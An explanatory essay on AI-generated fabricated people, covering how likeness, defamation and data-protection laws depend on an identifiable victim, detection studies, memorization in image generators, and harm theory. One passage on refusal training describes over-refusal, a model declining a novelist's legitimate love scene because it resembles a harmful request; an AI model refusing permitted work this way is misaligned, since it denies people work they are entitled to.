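# AI-fabricated people and harm without an identifiable victim: how to write, train and test the rules

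## What a fabricated person is, and why rules usually look for a real one

Suppose a man gives an image generator some photographs of a teacher in his town, has it make a realistic sexual picture of her, and posts the result. He then has it make another picture with the same pose and room, but with an invented woman. People usually call the picture of the teacher a sexual deepfake, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written rules with such pictures in mind. Those rules mostly don't cover the second picture, because they depend on the identity of the person shown and the invented woman is not a real person.

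A fabricated person is a human figure or identity made with AI and presented in image, voice or text, which corresponds to no one who has lived. Such figures have many harmless uses in games, advertisements and training videos. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025) also describes synthetic faces that serve as social media identities for spam, fraud and misinformation. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Anyone who writes a rule for an AI system has to decide how to treat fabricated people, but legislators drafted most of the available wording for real ones.

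### Three cases that look alike

A generator produces a wholly synthetic person from general patterns it has learned from many photographs, and the user supplies no particular face. A composite combines the features or data of several real people, such as one woman's eyes, another's voice and a third's life story, and none of them need be recognisable in the result. A third kind pairs a real person's likeness with a new name, such as a teacher's face captioned "Anna, 24, from Leeds".

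"Anna" is the real teacher with a made-up name and age, not a fabricated person. The teacher's colleagues will recognise her at once, and a law that protects her likeness protects it under any caption. The composite is harder to classify, because blending is a matter of degree. If one contributor dominates the blend enough, her sister will recognise her. A stranger scrolling past cannot tell these cases apart, because each shows a plausible woman he has never met.

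### What the identifiable person does in a rule

An identifiable person is a real individual whom others can recognise from the content or single out using other information. Each law sets its own test for this. Most define the wrong in terms of that person, treat their consent as deciding whether the act was wrongful, and make them the one who can complain or sue.

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain "digital forgeries" online, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison if the person depicted is an adult and three if the person is a minor. The Act defines a digital forgery as an "intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual" made or altered by technological means. The individual must appear in whole or in part, with their "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" visible. A unique birthmark is enough, and no name is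 required. The forgery must also look, to a reasonable person, "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual", but an invented woman has no authentic depiction to compare it with. Prosecutors cannot ignore this requirement because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out, the government has to prove every element beyond reasonable doubt.

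Defamation law has worked this way for much longer. England's Defamation Act 2013 requires "serious harm to the reputation of the claimant", and American courts ask whether a statement was "of and concerning" the person who sues. An invented woman has no reputation to lose. But invention is not a complete defence. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones, whom it said it had invented. A real barrister of that name sued, and readers testified that they had taken the sketch to be about him. The House of Lords let his damages stand because liability depended on whom readers recognised, whatever the writer had meant.

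Data protection law also depends on there being a real person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which keeps the EU wording on this point, defines personal data as information relating to an "identified or identifiable natural person". A portrait of a fabricated person doesn't relate to any such person, although the photographs used to train the generator may well. The definition will probably last. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October that the member states had agreed to keep it in their position on the EU's pending reform of its digital laws, though they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

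The real person's second role is to give or refuse consent. Under the American Act, publishing a forgery of an adult is an offence only if she did not consent to the publication, and agreeing to the making of a picture does not count as agreeing to its release. The prosecution must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause her harm, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate material of an "identifiable natural person" without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the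 AI Act* (2026).

Consent separates a picture that an adult performer agreed to from the same picture of the teacher. The question of consent has no answer for the invented woman, since there was nobody to agree or refuse. A drafter could conclude that consent is always missing and forbid every such picture, or that there is no one to wrong and allow them all. The European Union settled the point for its own ban in the recitals, which explain the articles. They exclude "material that does not depict identifiable natural persons" from the ban. Sexual images of children are a separate matter. The neighbouring ban on child sexual abuse material does not require an identifiable person and has no consent clause. The Anderegg ruling addresses how far American law may reach such images when the children do not exist.

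The Regulation deliberately excludes the invented woman. A ban on images restricts expression, and the Regulation justifies its ban as "closely tailored" partly because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. Requiring an identifiable person also keeps painters, novelists and medical illustrators outside the ban without listing them as exceptions. A drafter who drops that requirement will need another way to keep the ban narrow.

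The real person's third role is to invoke the rule. Since May 2026, platforms covered by the American Act have had to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted, or someone she has authorised, must sign the request, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual. A stranger disgusted by the invented woman's picture cannot file a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

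Private lawsuits also depend on a real depicted person. In *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), written for the National Association of Attorneys General, David Leibert notes that the Act gives victims no express right to sue. A 2022 federal law lets depicted individuals sue whoever disclosed their intimate images, but both he and the Congressional Research Service considered it unsettled in 2025 whether that right extends to digital forgeries. Some states, including New York, expressly allow such suits. Under the doctrine of standing, a US federal court will hear a plaintiff only if she has suffered a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, so general dismay at a picture is not enough.

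A rule can survive without a plaintiff because prosecutors and regulators may act on their own initiative, but enforcement is less certain. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. Its example is North Carolina, where a state framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but also states that it creates no enforceable right. The paper is about government use of AI, but the distinction applies here too. When no one holds a right, enforcing the duty depends on an official noticing the breach and caring about it, whereas the teacher will notice and will certainly care.

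### One Act, two answers

The EU's AI Act also requires people who use AI professionally to make a "deep fake" to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as a picture, sound or video that AI has made or altered, that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or true. Read literally, the phrase "existing persons" again excludes the invented woman.

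The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared on 20 July, two weeks before the duty began to apply, and they reject the literal reading. Under the guidelines, the content need only resemble someone who "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed in reality". Realistic AI-generated avatars and personas count as persons. Depictions of dragons or of people flying unaided do not trigger the duty, because they have no potential to mislead. The law firm Greenberg Traurig had already concluded from the draft that a natural-looking fictitious person is a deep fake even where no identifiable rights-holder is involved. According to another law firm, Reed Smith, technology companies had hoped the final version would be narrower, but it was not.

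This reading strains the word "existing". The Commission argues that the duty is meant to reduce deception, and that a convincing face deceives whether or not it belongs to a real person. Its guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could still read the word literally. For now, a realistic synthetic influencer who tries out a sponsored product needs a label, but an AI voice for an audiobook character does not, as long as nobody is deceived about who is narrating. The maker's intentions are irrelevant, but the likely audience matters, and content can need a label even if it would fool only the children or elderly people in that audience.

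So the same Act's ban on intimate material does not cover the invented woman, but its labelling duty does. The ban protects the woman in the picture, so she has to be real. The labelling duty protects viewers, who can be deceived whether or not she exists. New York's law on synthetic performers in advertising likewise requires disclosure to the audience. But a label remedies only deception, so a sexual picture of the invented woman fully meets the labelling duty if it is clearly labelled.

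### Can people tell?

Early experiments suggested that viewers could not easily spot an invented face. If they could, the case for protecting them would be weak. Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to sort real faces from synthetic ones, and they were right 48 percent of the time, which is about chance. The synthetic faces also got higher ratings for trustworthiness. Miller and colleagues (2023) then found that people judged White AI faces to be human more often than they did real human faces. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which reviews this work, attributes the racial imbalance to the generators' training data and notes that the participants who made the most mistakes in Miller's experiment were also the most confident.

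Newer results disagree sharply. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants averaged 54 percent accuracy on portraits, and repeated sessions helped only a little. They needed more than ten seconds per image to do meaningfully better than chance, which is longer than most people spend on a picture in a feed. The participants came largely through personal and professional networks and probably knew more about AI than the public does, so the public's accuracy may be lower. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 85.2 percent and a median of 90 percent. Between August 2025 and January 2026, its 1,664 participants, aged 20 to 69, judged portraits from generators available in July 2025. People using computers scored 3.65 percentage points higher than people using phones. Confident participants did better, the reverse of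 Miller's finding.

The two experiments used different pictures and recruited differently, and either could account for much of the gap. The larger sample makes it hard to maintain the 2026 review's claim that observers can no longer separate generated portraits from photographs. But 85 percent still means about one wrong answer in seven, from people who knew they were taking a test, on images from generators that are now well over a year old. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 283 people with exceptional face recognition skills against 381 ordinary participants and found that the first group was better at picking out synthetic faces. A rule that relies on viewers to protect themselves would depend on an unusual minority.

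These experiments also test only whether someone can tell that a picture came from a generator, while a rule has to address whether the woman in it exists. Generators make pictures of real people too, as *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) shows. Even a perfect detector would label both the teacher's picture and the invented woman's as AI-generated.

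### The rules that AI companies write

AI companies also write rules, in the form of published usage policies that set out what customers may do with their models. Customers accept the policy when they open an account, and the company can refuse a request, warn the user or close the account if they break it. A policy can forbid things that are legal. It also doesn't need a plaintiff, because a company that runs its own service can look for violations in the requests and outputs that pass through it, whether or not anyone complains. So the third of the identifiable person's jobs is largely unnecessary, though a company that releases a model for others to download gives up most of this ability to look for violations. The other two jobs still matter, because someone has to write down what the wrong is, and a policy that copies the phrase "without the person's consent" from a statute has the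 same gap as the statute.

Developers can build a rule like this into the model itself through refusal training, which teaches the model which requests to decline, wholly or in part. The developer collects sample requests, decides which of them the model should answer, and pairs each with a suitable response. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make such responses more likely. Often, human graders or another model then score new answers against the written rule, and further training favours answers like those that scored well. The European Union lists refusal training, usage restrictions, and filters on prompts and outputs among the safeguards that providers might use to keep their systems from falling under the new bans.

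Under this basic method, the model may learn a pattern from the examples that the developer never intended. If every sexual request marked "decline" names a celebrity, the model may learn to react to famous names. It will then draw the invented woman, and it may also draw the teacher if the user describes her without naming her. If sexual requests of every kind are marked "decline", the model may refuse to help a novelist with a love scene between two characters. Declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. The developer cannot fix either fault just by telling the model to check whether the woman is real, because a request for "a red-haired woman of about thirty" reads the same whether the user has made her up or is describing his neighbour.

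## Check whether a real person is behind the invented one

A company that runs an image generator can rarely prove that the woman in a picture does not exist, but it can check for ways a real woman might have got there. The user may have named her, uploaded her photograph or described her. The model may have reproduced her face from its training data. Or the picture may, whatever the cause, look so much like her that people who know her would recognise her. It makes sense to check in that order, because the company has the request before the model generates anything but often learns of a resemblance only after someone complains.

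### What the user supplied

An uploaded photograph nearly always shows that a real person is behind the invented one, whatever name the user gives the result. The same is true of a small add-on that a user has trained on photographs of one person, such as thirty pictures of one woman, and attached to a downloaded model, because the purpose of such an add-on is to reproduce that person. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews earlier work linking the copying of training images to the size of the training set, repeated images and the capacity of the model, and notes that add-ons with more capacity copy more strongly.

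An image model given a real person's name may not draw that person's face. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four downloadable image models on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries, from film stars to near-unknowns, and on altered versions of those names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. The models often drew famous people accurately. For names they had not learned, they made up a plausible face based on the sex and ethnicity the name suggested. The researchers could often tell learned names from unlearned ones without a photograph of the person, mainly because a learned name produces much the same face each time. On SDXL, the model that reproduced people most faithfully, their check separated real names from altered ones 79 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time for the better-known half of the list. For the most obscure tenth, it did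 about as well as guessing.

If a user types a real teacher's name, the model will probably draw a stranger. That picture may fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires the image to show her likeness, but posting it under her name can still hurt her reputation among people who have never met her. A rule should treat content that uses a real person's name as involving that person, even when the face is wrong. This includes a fake think tank that lists real researchers as its staff.

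It is hard to tell whether a description refers to a real person. "A red-haired woman of about thirty" fits many people, but adding the school where she works, the scar on her chin and the colour of her front door narrows it to one. A model cannot look her up, but it can check for details that add little to the description except to identify someone. It will sometimes be wrong, because novelists also include real schools and details like the colour of a front door.

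### Faces that come out of the training data

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. From many different faces, it learns what faces have in common. But if the same photograph and caption recur often in training, the model can learn to reproduce that photograph. Prompting it with the caption then produces a near-identical copy even when the starting noise changes, as *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes.

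*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) showed that this happens in large systems by recovering more than a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, including a portrait of a named woman. *This Person (Probably) Exists* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) had already found that some faces from an older type of generator clearly belonged to people in the training data, even though the generator had not copied any one photograph of them. The effect nearly disappeared once the training set included 880 people, but someone with far more pictures than everyone else could remain exposed even in a varied set.

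Exact copying has become much rarer since developers began removing duplicate images before training, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), though its example, the second version of Stable Diffusion, is now old. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) measured how copying declines as the training set grows, using small models trained on tiny pictures and 500 samples from each model. With 100 training pictures, 483 of the samples were copies. With 500 pictures, 103 were copies, and with 2,000 or more, none were. Training a model on 1,000 pictures for three times as long raised the number of copies from 2 to 24.

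Those are toy models, and the makers of many leading generators do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot compare the output with the originals. The best recent evidence on faces comes from collections of synthetic portraits that researchers build to train face-recognition software. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) examined nine of these collections in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*. They found the real person most similar to each synthetic person, then did the same for each real person, leaving out that person's own pictures. The score is the percentage chance that a random synthetic person is closer to their nearest real match than a random real person is to theirs. A score of 50 means that the synthetic people are no closer to real people than real people are to one another.

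Three of the nine collections scored above 50 against real photographs that had gone into making them: IDNet at 57.1, SFace2 at 68.5 and CemiFace at 93.3. CemiFace contained five real photographs among the 55 pictures of each supposedly synthetic person, but its score stayed near 89 after the team removed them. Its makers had used real people's facial features to steer the generator, and this raised the score more than the training data did. In most of the collections, fewer than 5 percent of the pictures drew mainly on one real person. The ten real photographs closest to a generated picture more typically showed six to eight different people, roughly as one would expect of a composite.

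*FaceKit* (2026) applied a similar baseline to synthetic portraits of patients with rare diseases. Children who share a syndrome can look alike by coincidence, so the paper compared the synthetic faces with real patients whose pictures the generator had not seen. The synthetic faces were no more similar to patients whose pictures the generator had seen than to those it had not.

Generators therefore seem to copy a particular person only rarely, and for known reasons, at least in the systems that researchers can inspect. Developers can do most of the prevention before release by removing duplicate images, limiting how many pictures any one person contributes, and checking samples against the training set. They should also know what is in that set, because training a generator on images of real abuse victims is a problem that checking for resemblance can't solve.

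### Chance resemblance

Even a generator that copies nobody will produce faces that look like somebody. Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers, scores how close two lists are, and declares a match when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is strict enough that two different people match only once in a million comparisons. Compare one invented face with everyone in a population of 340 million, about that of the United States, and the expected number of matches is

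340,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 340.

None of those 340 people has any connection to the picture. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that nobody matches is about e⁻³⁴⁰, which is effectively zero. At a false-match rate of one in a thousand, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues took from guidance on automated border checks, the expected number of false matches rises to 340,000. To bring it below one, the software would have to produce fewer than one false match in 340 million comparisons, and at that setting it would also miss many true matches.

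The same arithmetic explains why, at the one-in-a-thousand setting, practically every synthetic face in their experiment matched someone in a set of 4.2 million real photographs, including faces from generators that had not been trained on those photographs. Each face should have about 4,200 false matches at that setting, so a match is no evidence that a real person is behind the face. The calculation is only a rough guide, because an error rate measured on one set of pictures does not apply exactly to another. For a set of 70,000 photographs it predicts 70 false matches per face, yet one program found any match for only 1 to 20 percent of the faces, depending on the collection, while another found a match for at least 95 percent.

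Resemblance to a real person cannot be the test, then, because every realistic face resembles someone. Asking whether a real person feels the picture resembles her would not help either, since a popular picture may well reach a few of the 340.

### Which resemblances should count

One option is to ask what the maker intended. A company that runs its own model often has good evidence of this in the request, and a user who asks for "that actress, but change the name" has answered the question. Elsewhere intent is much harder to establish. In October 2026 the advertising research company DecryptAds reported on recipe websites with AI-made authors. One of them, AddCakes, belongs to a baker named Elena, supposedly a busy mother who found cake recipes too complicated. DecryptAds counted five distinct images of the British actress Emily Blunt among Elena's pictures, according to Tech Times UK's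 *AI Scammers Use Fake Emily Blunt to Promote Recipes* (2026). (The report linked about 2,100 domains to such sites, but Tech Times UK warns against treating them all as confirmed AI recipe sites.)

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Recipe Scammers Are Using an AI-Generated Emily Blunt as a Slop Puppet*, suggests that the site's operator is either betting that nobody will recognise Blunt or hoping that her face will attract readers. The operator is anonymous, and the only clue to their location is an X account that points to Morocco, so an intent test would require Blunt to prove the state of mind of someone she may never find. She shouldn't have to, because Elena is a real woman's face with a new name, like "Anna" in the earlier example.

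A test based on intent also fails when the maker does not know where a face came from. The company Particle6 created Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress". In July 2026, CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* reported that Norwood would play a leading role. In STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'*, the performer Briony Monroe says that she looks strikingly similar to Norwood in one medieval-themed picture, and that people around her agreed. Particle6 replied that it had not used her likeness, image, voice or data in any way, and that the resemblance was coincidental. Monroe's union, Equity, has sought legal advice for her.

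Both sides could be sincere. Dominic Lees, who studies the use of AI on screen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that even a model's developer does not know the origins of its output. Particle6 can vouch for the reference pictures and prompts it used, but probably not for every photograph used to train the underlying models. Monroe's evidence has a weakness too, because by her own account Norwood's face changes from clip to clip, and each new version is another chance to resemble one of the many young actresses. Coincidence would sooner or later produce a striking likeness in one picture, but so would copying, which is why Equity's complaint about a lack of transparency, quoted in The Laconia Daily Sun, is fair.

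A recognition test avoids much of this argument. The picture meets the test if a reasonable person who knows Monroe, seeing it as published, would take it to be her. The same question decided *Hulton v Jones*. If casting directors believe that Monroe has sold her face to an AI company, she may lose work whether the likeness was copied or accidental. The test can also cover a caption, a voice, a uniform or a birthmark, none of which a face-matching program uses.

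The standard needs to be stricter than "looks like", though. Remarking that Norwood looks a bit like your cousin isn't enough. You would have to take her for your cousin, for example by ringing your cousin to ask about her new film. A fair test would show the picture to people who know Monroe, without mentioning her, and ask who it is. Friends who have already heard about the dispute are unreliable because they have her in mind before they look.

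The recognition test misses people whose acquaintances never see the picture. It is also little use to a model handling a request, because the model doesn't know the people who might recognise someone in the picture. A drafter also has to accept that the test will occasionally catch a maker who did nothing wrong. It is reasonable to ask such a maker to remove or alter the picture, but punishment should depend on what the maker knew.

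Software can apply a measured similarity threshold automatically. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) describes researchers discarding synthetic faces that score too close to others, and one team that did so discarded only 0.4 percent. *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities* (2026) instead designs artificial identities to fall in the gaps between real ones. It tested a million of them against 360,000 real people and found no collisions. But 360,000 is about a tenth of one percent of the American population, and the method offers no assurance about anyone else. Covering everyone would require a face database of the whole country, which would itself threaten people's privacy.

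The choice of software matters even more. For one pair of face collections, Borsukiewicz and colleagues got a match rate of 0.3 percent with one program and 97.4 percent with another. The scores also match human judgement better for some groups than for others. When Alper and colleagues asked people to rate how closely generated celebrities resembled the originals, the ratings' correlation with the software's score was 0.74 for White faces, 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces, and it was lower for women than for men. A threshold written into a rule would therefore protect Black and Asian people and women less well. Comparing whole images instead of faces can also produce errors. Majhi and Bagchi found that a copy detector calibrated in one natural way wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 pictures that the model had not memorised.

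Of these, recognition is the best test. Intent works as a shortcut when it is clear from the request, and a high similarity score is a good reason to have a person review the case.

### A decision procedure

The "ordinary likeness rules" below are the laws and policies that already protect real people, including the laws on intimate images and defamation and the company's own impersonation policy. A recognisable composite may also give rise to claims for passing off, misleading conduct and misuse of publicity rights, according to Lawyers Weekly.

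1. Read the request. If the user has named a real person, uploaded a picture or recording of one, attached an add-on trained on one, or given details that single one out, apply the ordinary likeness rules.
2. If the request points to nobody, consider whether the model has copied someone. A close match to a training image, or a distinctive face that keeps coming back from the same prompt, calls for human review. If the reviewer finds a real person, apply the ordinary likeness rules.
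3. Ask whether a reasonable person who knows a particular individual would take the result, with its caption and setting, to be that individual. If so, apply the ordinary likeness rules, even if the maker meant nothing by it. Ask again whenever someone complains.
4. Otherwise, treat the figure as a fabricated person. A similarity score alone does not change this, and neither does a stranger's remark that she looks familiar.

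## Name who or what is harmed when nobody is depicted

Once a reviewer has found no real person behind a figure, anyone who still wants to restrict it has to say who else it harms. The usual starting point is the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the only good reason to force a competent adult to do something, or to stop, is "to prevent harm to others". Neither the adult's own good nor other people's disgust is enough.

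*The Limits of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Mill never defined harm. In 1984, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined it as a setback to someone's interests that results from another person's wrongful act or omission. An interest is anything a person has a stake in, such as her savings, health or reputation. Harm in this sense requires both a setback and a wrong. A baker who loses income because a better baker opens next door isn't harmed, because nobody has wronged him. He also isn't harmed if a stranger tells a malicious lie about him that nobody believes, because he is no worse off.

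For Feinberg, preventing harm is a good reason for a criminal law only if the law would work and probably no equally effective alternative would have fewer drawbacks. Neither he nor Mill requires a named victim. Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, even if nobody was harmed, because the damage or risk may fall "either to an individual or to the public". But he would not punish "constructive injury", a merely contingent harm to society from conduct that breaks no specific duty and hurts no "assignable individual", because he thought society could tolerate it for the sake of freedom. So a drafter does not have to name a victim, but the damage or risk has to be definite.

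Philosophers disagree about how much the word "harm" should cover. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, warns that the principle no longer protects liberty if any negative effect counts as harm, and he finds no welfare-based version plausible. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, call a related difficulty the "scope problem". A second dispute affects labelling. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* explains that some readers think Mill would restrict only conduct that is itself harmful, while others think he would also restrict harmless conduct if that prevents harm. Most synthetic presenters in training videos hurt nobody. A duty to label them all makes sense only on the second reading, because the duty is meant to let viewers trust videos that have no label.

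### Who else can lose

Suppose a plumber buys two hundred five-star reviews attributed to customers who do not exist, each with an AI-made face and a story about a burst pipe. A householder who hires him because of the reviews may pay for worse work than she would have got elsewhere. She is the person most obviously harmed, because he deceived her and she acted on it. Her neighbour, who read the same reviews but hired someone else, has lost nothing.

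The honest plumber who would have got the job is also harmed. Mill thought that a disappointed competitor has no complaint unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Inventing customers is fraud, so this plumber has one. A human actor who loses a part to an openly synthetic performer such as Tilly Norwood has also suffered a real setback, but by Mill's test nobody has wronged the actor unless the makers deceived someone or took something that wasn't theirs.

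Members of a depicted group can be harmed even if nobody buys anything. Videos of invented immigrants boasting about benefit fraud may change how viewers treat real immigrants. This is group harm, which means damaging the standing or safety of a class of real people by depicting an invented member. Some legal systems treat part of it as group libel.

People who neither belong to the group nor see the content may also be at risk. An invented witness who describes a man in a red van outside a school could send an angry crowd after a real driver. This harm is harder to prove because it depends on somebody else's decision, and the crowd might have formed anyway.

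The last group that may be harmed is everyone who relies on a shared institution, such as product reviews or public consultation. If an agency receives 10,000 comments on a proposed rule and 6,000 come from invented citizens, officials learn less about what the public thinks and each real comment carries less weight. If officials respond by ignoring all comments, real citizens lose their say, including those who never saw a fake comment.

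Suppose the sexual picture of the invented woman is clearly labelled as AI-made and sold to an adult who wanted an AI-made picture. The buyer isn't deceived, rival sellers don't lose business to fraud, and no institution relies on the picture being genuine. The people who might still be harmed are women as a group and any real person whom a viewer might go on to mistreat. For either harm, the drafter needs evidence as well as a plausible account of how the picture causes it.

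### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose a seller uses invented reviewers to charge ten cents more for a phone cable, and two million people buy one. Together they lose

2,000,000 × $0.10 = $200,000.

If he had stolen that sum from one person, she would go to the police, but none of the two million buyers has a reason to sue. Filing a claim costs far more than ten cents, and most buyers will never learn that the reviewers did not exist. This is diffuse harm, a loss spread over many people who each lose or know too little to complain. Lawyers can sometimes combine such claims in a class action, but finding two million buyers and paying each of them ten cents could easily cost more than the payments themselves. A consumer agency can bring one case over the whole sum.

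The total is only as accurate as the ten-cent estimate. If the reviews raised the price by one cent, the loss is $20,000, and if buyers would have paid the same without them, it is zero. Multiplying any guess by a large number of people can make it look alarming, so a drafter needs to estimate the individual loss first. Researchers have measured such losses for fake reviews, and the rule on fake reviewers has to use their figures.

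In that example one seller caused the whole loss. Feinberg also described accumulative harm, which many people's actions cause together although no single person's action is enough to cause it. Kernohan (1995) gives the example of car exhaust in *Rights against Polluters*. No one car emits enough to hurt anybody, but the exhaust from many cars can build up to an unhealthy level. Similarly, if a thousand sellers each post twenty invented reviews on a site, its ratings may become useless, yet removing any one seller's reviews would hardly improve them.

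Kernohan argues that the language of rights cannot justify protection against harms like these. A person with lungs damaged by car exhaust cannot point to a driver who violated her rights, because no single driver did enough to hurt her. He concludes that regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests, which polluted air sets back no matter how many drivers contributed to it.

A seller may still object that his own twenty reviews made no difference. One answer is to calculate their expected cost. Suppose buyers will abandon the site once the number of fakes reaches some limit, equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 20,000, and that the collapse would cost buyers $1 million. Each fake then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of triggering the collapse, so its expected cost is $50, and his twenty cost $1,000. This answer is less convincing if trust fades so gradually that no single review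 makes a noticeable difference. But a drafter doesn't need to settle that, because the rule will bind every seller. The relevant comparison is between a site with 20,000 fakes and a site with none.

Kernohan (1998) later extended the idea from air pollution to culture. He argues that an oppressive culture spreads false assumptions about who is entitled to what, and that this "cultural pollution" harms people's self-respect and their knowledge of what is good, often without their noticing. He concludes that a liberal state committed to equality must take a strong role in reforming the culture. On this view, pictures of invented women could together harm real women even if no single picture does. But the argument also applies to novels, sermons and advertisements, which shape self-respect too, and few liberals would want the state to supervise those. The harm is also difficult to establish.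 Scientists can measure exhaust in the air and its effects on the lungs, but damage to self-respect is much harder to trace to a source. A drafter who relies on cultural pollution should therefore have to show a measurable effect, such as a change in how viewers treat real women.

### Are invented people like counterfeit money?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023), in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, argued for a much broader rule. He wanted to outlaw both making and "passing along" "counterfeit people", the AI fabrications that anybody can now pass off as real people online. He compared them to fake money, which societies have always punished severely because it undermines the trust on which everyone depends. Counterfeit people fool us easily, he argued, because we naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as having beliefs and desires. He called this habit the intentional stance,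 and said even experts find it almost impossible to resist. Whoever controls the counterfeits can therefore exploit our fears and attention, which threatens democracy because it depends on the informed consent of the governed.

His model for enforcement was the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that stops scanners from copying them. AI companies would add a similar watermark to their output, and phones and computers would warn users when they detected it. Companies would be liable for misuse without proof of negligence or bad intent, and executives would risk life in prison. Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, revived the proposal for the United States. He would forbid anyone to present machine output as human and stop chatbots from using the first person, with exceptions for obvious parody. His separate ban on deepfakes protects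 only "living people's voices and images", so an invented face would fall under his general ban on passing machines off as human.

The comparison with money shows a harm that a search for individual victims would miss. The shopkeeper left holding a forged note loses money, but everyone else must now check their change too. Similarly, if invented people are common enough, a real stranger who writes to you for help has to prove that she exists.

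In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) questions whether counterfeiting money historically hurt society. He argues that it threatened rulers, who needed to collect taxes in the same currency they paid out, but that it sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were short. In a comment on the essay, Tim Worstall distinguished coins of cheap metal, which destroyed confidence, from good coins struck outside the royal mint, which cost the king his fee. The philosopher John Danaher goes further and suspects that some of the alarm comes from educated professionals whose advantages AI is eroding. Danaher accepts that a motive doesn't refute an argument, and the fear of manipulation should be judged on its own evidence. But Worstall's distinction is useful to drafters, because a rule against synthetic presenters may protect viewers from deception or human presenters from competition,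 and its supporters should say which.

Schliesser also thinks Dennett asks too much of democracy, which has never had a fully informed public and gets by with parties, the press and interest groups. He worries most that fear of deception will lead governments to go too far and build a surveillance society. Any rule that requires people to prove they are human before they can speak carries that risk.

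Another objection, from commenters on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, was that Dennett's own theory undermines his argument. On that theory, a system has beliefs if treating it as having them is useful, so they asked what makes it counterfeit. Other commenters replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. That reply seems right, and the practical worry remains either way, because a thousand invented voters mislead an official whether or not the software behind them believes anything.

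The comparison with forged banknotes fails because they have hardly any use except to pass as real, whereas people have always invented other people for good reasons. A novelist's characters deceive nobody, because readers know they are fictional. Mary Ann Evans published as George Eliot, and her readers still got the book they had paid for. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which suggested more than one person. The state fined her, and in 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets violated the right to free speech.

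In each of these cases the audience could judge the book or the argument on its merits. It is different when people rely on the speaker's existence, number or qualifications. A pen name becomes a fraud when the invented author is a cancer specialist recommending a treatment, and so does an invented parents' group when an agency is counting parents. The invented baker behind a recipe site does no harm on this account if somebody tested the recipe, but if nobody did, a reader whose cake collapses has wasted ingredients by relying on a false assurance. Dennett's ban on creating counterfeit people can't survive on this account, but his ban on passing them along can if it is narrowed to passing off an invented person to someone who relies on that person being real and is harmed as a result.

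### Wrongs without losers

Legal moralists would say that the law can ban an act without finding anyone it harms. In their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an act's wrongness is itself a reason to ban it, although other considerations may outweigh that reason. For two prominent moralists, the English judge Patrick Devlin and the legal philosopher Michael Moore, those considerations include privacy and liberty. A moralist could therefore condemn a degrading picture of an invented woman without wanting to punish a man who makes one at home and shows it to nobody. Devlin's best example is cruelty to animals, which he thought the law should punish simply because it is wrong. His opponent H. L. A. Hart replied that the animals' suffering is enough reason to punish it.

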